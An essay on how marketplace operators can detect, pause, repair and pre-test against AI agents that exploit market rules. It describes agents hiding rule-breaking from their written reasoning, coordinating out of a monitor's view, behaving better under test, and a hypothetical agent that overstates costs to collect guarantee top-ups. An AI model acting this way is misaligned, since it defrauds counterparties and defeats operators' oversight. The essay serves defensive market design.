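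If an agent's written reasoning doesn't mention breaking a rule, that is weak evidence that the agent is complying. In the second-hand market, many agents promised one item to several buyers without mentioning the conflict in their reasoning. In one experiment covered by *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the model whose written reasoning best matched its behaviour still kept prices above the competitive level. Recent work also finds that written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their decisions.

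Operators could make this worse by punishing agents for what they write. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that if agents openly discuss fixing prices, training them against the monitor would encourage them to coordinate in less visible ways. The agent's owner or the company that hosts the model also usually holds the reasoning, so the operator may never see it unless the marketplace's terms require access.

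Investigators can rerun an AI agent, which FERC could never do with a trader. The operator could put copies of the buyer and seller agents in a test version of the market where the cancellation payment is zero. If the buyer stops placing and then cancelling orders, the payment was probably driving the behaviour, whatever reason the agent wrote down at the time. The test needs the same model, instructions and memory, and it needs many repetitions because agents don't behave identically each time. An agent that recognises a test might also behave better than usual. Even a clear result would explain only the agent's behaviour, so investigators would still need the dated instructions and profit reports to find out what the owner knew.

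## How should a market be redesigned once AI agents have found an exploit?

In a hypothetical task exchange, AI agents sell data analysis to other agents. A seller has to set up for each job, for instance by renting computing power, before it knows what the job will pay. To attract sellers, the operator guarantees their set-up costs, much as CAISO guaranteed power plants their bids. If a job pays less than the seller's stated cost, the operator pays the difference.

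One agent has worked out that nobody checks the stated cost. It states a cost of $80 for a job that costs it $40 and pays $30. The operator adds a $50 top-up to cover the stated cost, so the agent makes $40 on a job that would otherwise have lost it $10.

An operator that has confirmed an exploit like this can pause the guarantee, hold or reverse payments, correct the rule, or change the market's design. It is sensible to take these steps in that order, because the quick ones limit the damage while the operator works on the slow ones.

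### Stopping the money

The operator only has to know which payment is going wrong in order to pause it. Speed matters because copies of one model could all start using the exploit at once.

A pause is of little use if it takes as long to approve as a repair. In 2021 a faulty update made Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service that runs as software on a blockchain, pay some users far too much in rewards. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, as saying that there were no controls to switch the payments off and that any change required a seven-day process. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process existed to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. According to a newsletter from Compound, the repair passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0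 and took effect on 8 October. A separate proposal to switch off the rewards was cancelled two days earlier.

Pauses also hurt honest sellers, and they can last for years. The 2011 suspension of virtual bidding at California's borders was still in force in 2015, when FERC ordered CAISO to delete the rules for reinstating it.

A narrower pause does less harm. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes circuit breakers that start by raising fees or limiting how often particular agents can act, and halt all non-essential activity only as a last step. In the task exchange, the operator might temporarily cap its guarantee at $50 per job. That would cut the dishonest agent's profit from $40 to $10 and leave an honest seller with a $40 cost unaffected.

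Holding payments lets work continue. Suppose the operator always pays top-ups two weeks late and the agent does 20 jobs a day. If the operator discovers the exploit after ten days, it still has the $10,000 in its account. The drawback is that honest sellers wait two weeks to be reimbursed for money they have already spent.

Reversing a payment is harder, because the operator has to find the owner and the money. The operator should also be careful about how much it takes back. An honest seller would have received a $10 top-up for the same job, so the operator has a good claim to $40 of the $50 but a weak claim to the other $10.

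### Three repairs to the guarantee

The operator could cap the guarantee at 110 percent of a cost it has verified, similar to the cap CAISO puts on bids from sellers with market power. It could subtract what the seller earned elsewhere on the exchange, which is $25 in this example. Or it could abolish the guarantee. The table compares the dishonest seller, which states a cost of $80, with an honest one that states its true cost of $40. Both earn $30 from the buyer.

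| Rule | Top-up, dishonest seller | Profit, dishonest seller | Top-up, honest seller | Profit, honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guarantee | $50 | $40 | $10 | $0 |
| Cap at 110% of verified cost | $14 | $4 | $10 | $0 |
| Subtract $25 earned elsewhere | $25 | $15 | $0 | −$10 |
| No guarantee | $0 | −$10 | $0 | −$10 |

(The profits are for this one job and leave out the $25.)

Subtracting other earnings is the worst of the three repairs. The honest seller now loses money on the job, while the dishonest one can bring its top-up back to $50 by stating $105 instead of $80. It could also avoid the subtraction by doing its other work through a second account.

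The cap works much better, provided the operator can verify costs, but invoices alone are not enough to verify them. If the seller's owner also owns the company that rents out the computing power, that company can charge the seller $100 for computing power that costs $40 to provide. The verified cost is then $100, the guarantee is $110, and the owner makes $70, more than under the original rule. The operator would have to check costs against what other suppliers charge.

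Abolishing the guarantee removes the exploit completely, but honest sellers would then avoid any job that might pay less than $40, and some would leave the exchange. That may be acceptable if the exchange has plenty of sellers who can carry the risk, though such an exchange probably didn't need the guarantee.

### Changing the design with deposits

All three repairs keep the operator in charge of payments. A larger change would give the other agents a reason to check claims themselves.

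*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated shop where buyers learned a product's quality only after paying. Both buyers and sellers ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. At the platform's fixed prices, a seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality. In one version, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, a seller could also back its claim with a deposit, which was $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge that claim and received the deposit if it was false.

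A successful challenge turns the cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers successfully challenge a share *q* of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8*q* dollars, which is less than the $4 earned honestly once *q* exceeds one quarter.

Over five runs of each version, false sales fell from an average of 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13 percent of sales to 3 percent. Sellers' profits and buyers' benefits both rose. Deposits also addressed a weakness of ratings, which matter less to a seller that is about to leave. When the researchers asked the sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, all of them intended to take advantage of the end of the simulation, though the questions may have suggested the idea.

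Deposits were less effective when the researchers sent the sellers messages about a price war. False sales then averaged 8.0 with deposits and 9.8 without them, a difference too small to mean much over five runs.

The task exchange would be harder to protect this way, because a buyer can see whether an analysis is good but not what it cost the seller to set up. The operator would have to check that cost itself. If it audited one job in ten, it would have to require a deposit of about $400 to offset a $40 gain, and many honest sellers couldn't afford that.

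### Who should be able to change the rules?

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that a market needs its guardrails in advance because AI agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant. The authority to use those guardrails should also be in place beforehand. CAISO (2010) proposed its power to suspend virtual bidding before that trading began, so traders knew about it when they entered the market, and CAISO didn't have to argue for it during an emergency.

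Participants need protection from an operator that uses such powers carelessly or for its own benefit. In California, FERC provided that protection. When limits on gas from the Aliso Canyon storage site threatened power supplies, FERC let CAISO suspend virtual bidding to keep the market efficient, but only in connection with two emergency measures. A private marketplace may have no such regulator, and its operator might run its own agents in competition with those of other participants.

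*Distributional AGI Safety* recommends several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. It also warns that powerful interests, or the AI systems themselves, could capture whatever central body enforces the rules. Compound's voting process guarded against such capture, but it also left Compound unable to react.

A way around this is to treat stopping a payment differently from writing a new rule. One trained person on duty could have the power to stop a payment, under conditions like these:

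- The pause ends after, say, 14 days unless an independent reviewer extends it.
- The operator publishes its reasons and applies the pause to everyone in the same position, including its own agents.
- Sellers receive the old rate for work they accepted before the pause, unless the operator can show that they used the exploit.

A permanent change would need notice, consultation and the reviewer's approval. CAISO's 2011 emergency filings worked roughly like this, and they still needed FERC's approval.

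*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes keeping the exact triggers for an intervention secret, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them, but sellers can't tell whether a secret trigger is fair. The operator could publish the grounds for a pause and show the exact numbers only to the reviewer.

### Testing before launch

Researchers tested one of California's rules on learning agents long before language models could trade. *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method* (Yu, Liu and Price, 2010) modeled the western grid with 23 Californian generating companies that learned to bid by trial and error. Without limits on market power, the companies learned to raise total payments 9.7 percent above the competitive level, even though they couldn't see each other's past bids. CAISO, where Price worked, had proposed a rule that cut certain bids to cost plus 10 percent.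 With that rule, payments were only 2 percent above the competitive level.

A simulation can reveal only the flaws that its agents are able to exploit, so the test was useful for studying market power but couldn't have revealed J.P. Morgan's first exploit. The simulated companies could bid up to 16 percent above cost but never below it, which ruled out a bid of -$30.

Operators can use language models to test a wider range of rules. Liu, Shang and Jin (2026), in *Diagon*, built a market in which 25 agents hired each other for tasks such as data analysis and document editing. The buyer had to pay half the agreed price and decided on the other half after seeing the work. Buyers underpaid for 14 percent of the work that met the standard. Some of this was probably misjudgement, since buyers also had trouble telling mediocre work from bad, but a real operator would want to know about the underpayment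 before launch.

Liu and colleagues also tested telling agents which family of models they were dealing with. Agents then traded much less outside their own family, and neither the quality of work nor their earnings improved. Such side effects are easier to fix in a test, because rules become hard to change once other software and past transactions depend on them.

None of these agents had the job of breaking the market, but an operator could give test agents that job. It could set up a copy of its exchange with play money and reward the agents for income that doesn't come from verified work. They should be free to enter any number, cancel at any time and open several accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes continuous testing of this kind for both individual agents and groups. If testing reveals a serious flaw, the operator would halt trading if necessary, patch the flaw and recertify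 the agents.

Rewards for reporting exploits give outsiders a reason to look for them too. To work, a reward must exceed what the finder expects to keep by using the exploit. The agent in the task exchange would make $24,000 in a month at 20 jobs a day. If its owner expects to keep half of that, reporting pays better when the reward is above $12,000.

Euler, another cryptocurrency lending service, offered up to $1 million for reports of flaws in its code, but in March 2023 an attacker used a flaw to take nearly $200 million. CryptoPotato reported that the flaw had been in the live code for eight months and that outside auditors had approved the code.

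Releasing a new market feature at small scale limits the losses from undiscovered flaws. When CAISO introduced virtual bidding in February 2011, it limited each trader's position at the borders to 5 percent of a line's capacity, according to FERC (2011). The limit was due to rise to 25 percent that October and to disappear after 16 months. By August, CAISO was asking for a waiver. The limits were meant to restrain market power and didn't stop the costly border trades, but customers would probably have lost more without them. However, an AI agent that can read the release schedule might wait to use an exploit until the limits rise.

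### The Poisoned Apple effect

A seller can also profit from the operator's reaction to a threat. *The Poisoned Apple Effect* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes how someone might release a technology they will never use so that a regulator picks different rules.

In their model, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to bargain for them over a sum of money. A regulator has already chosen the rules of the bargaining, such as whether the two sides may exchange messages and whether there is a deadline. The regulator knows which AI models each side would choose under each set of rules, and picks the rules with the fairest result. One example goes like this:

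1. Four AI models are available. The regulator picks Market 4, where Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50. The fairness score is 1.00.
2. Alice releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and the fairness score would drop to 0.976.
3. The regulator switches to Market 8, which now has the best score, 0.990.
4. Under the new rules neither side wants the fifth model. Alice gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46.

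Shapira and colleagues calculated more than 50,000 such cases from recorded games between 13 language models. Adding a model often helped one side and hurt the other, and in about a third of the cases where this happened, neither side used the added model. Opportunities for the trick are common in these calculated cases, but the study doesn't show that anyone has tried it.

They conclude that rules must adapt as AI develops. If the regulator left the rules alone after a release, its own measure of success got worse in about 40 percent of cases. But Alice's trick works only because the regulator adapts by a formula she can predict. In their setup, the regulator also can't ban the fifth model or consider who released it. In the example, an enforceable ban would have restored the original result.

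Similarly, a large seller in the task exchange might demonstrate an agent that exploits the guarantee, hoping that the operator abolishes it. Without the guarantee, the large seller can absorb an occasional $10 loss, but its smaller rivals may have to leave. An operator should therefore ask who gains from each possible repair, and prefer one that leaves honest sellers as well off as before.

### Proposals for whole agent economies

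Other proposals aim to limit the damage from exploits that nobody has found yet. Tomašev and colleagues suggest partly separating agents' markets from the human economy, perhaps by giving agents their own currency, which people could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. They have in mind the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading caused a sudden collapse in share prices. They accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and that no single company can decide how separate the agents' economy is. But the idea is practical for a single exchange, whose operator could pay sellers in credits, check the credits before converting them to dollars, and hold any suspicious payments.

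*Distributional AGI Safety*, by many of the same researchers, also considers a tiny tax on each interaction between agents, which would make it more expensive to search for exploits by brute force. At one cent per attempt, an agent that tries 100,000 different bids would pay $1,000, while a seller with 20 jobs a day would hardly notice. The tax wouldn't stop an agent that finds an exploit by reading the rules.

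*Agent Bazaar* trains the agents instead of redesigning the incentives. It scores agents on how their behaviour affects the whole market and uses reinforcement learning to improve the score. This could help where an operator supplies the agents itself, but in an open market, an owner who wants to exploit the rules can bring an agent without that training.

### Does patching create new exploits?

Critics often object that frequent repairs complicate the rules, which gives agents more to exploit. Many of J.P. Morgan's exploits combined rules that were harmless separately, and the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of rules. Twenty rules form 190 pairs, and a twenty-first adds 20 more.

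At Euler, the repair of one bug created a worse one. A security researcher known as Kankodu had reported the first bug for a reward. According to The Block's *Whitehat claims a bug fix inadvertently led to the $200M Euler attack*, the fix added a function that let users donate money to Euler's reserves without checking whether they could still cover their debts afterwards. The attacker borrowed heavily, donated enough to make their own position insolvent, and profited by liquidating it.

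This is a good argument against hasty patches, but leaving a known exploit open is rarely better. Where honest sellers can manage without a faulty payment, the operator can keep the rules simpler by deleting it instead of adding exceptions. It should also retest the whole rulebook after each change, including against every exploit it has seen before. AI agents make this testing much easier than it was for CAISO. In the task exchange, a test agent that controlled both a seller and its computing supplier might well discover the $70 exploit before the cap took effect.
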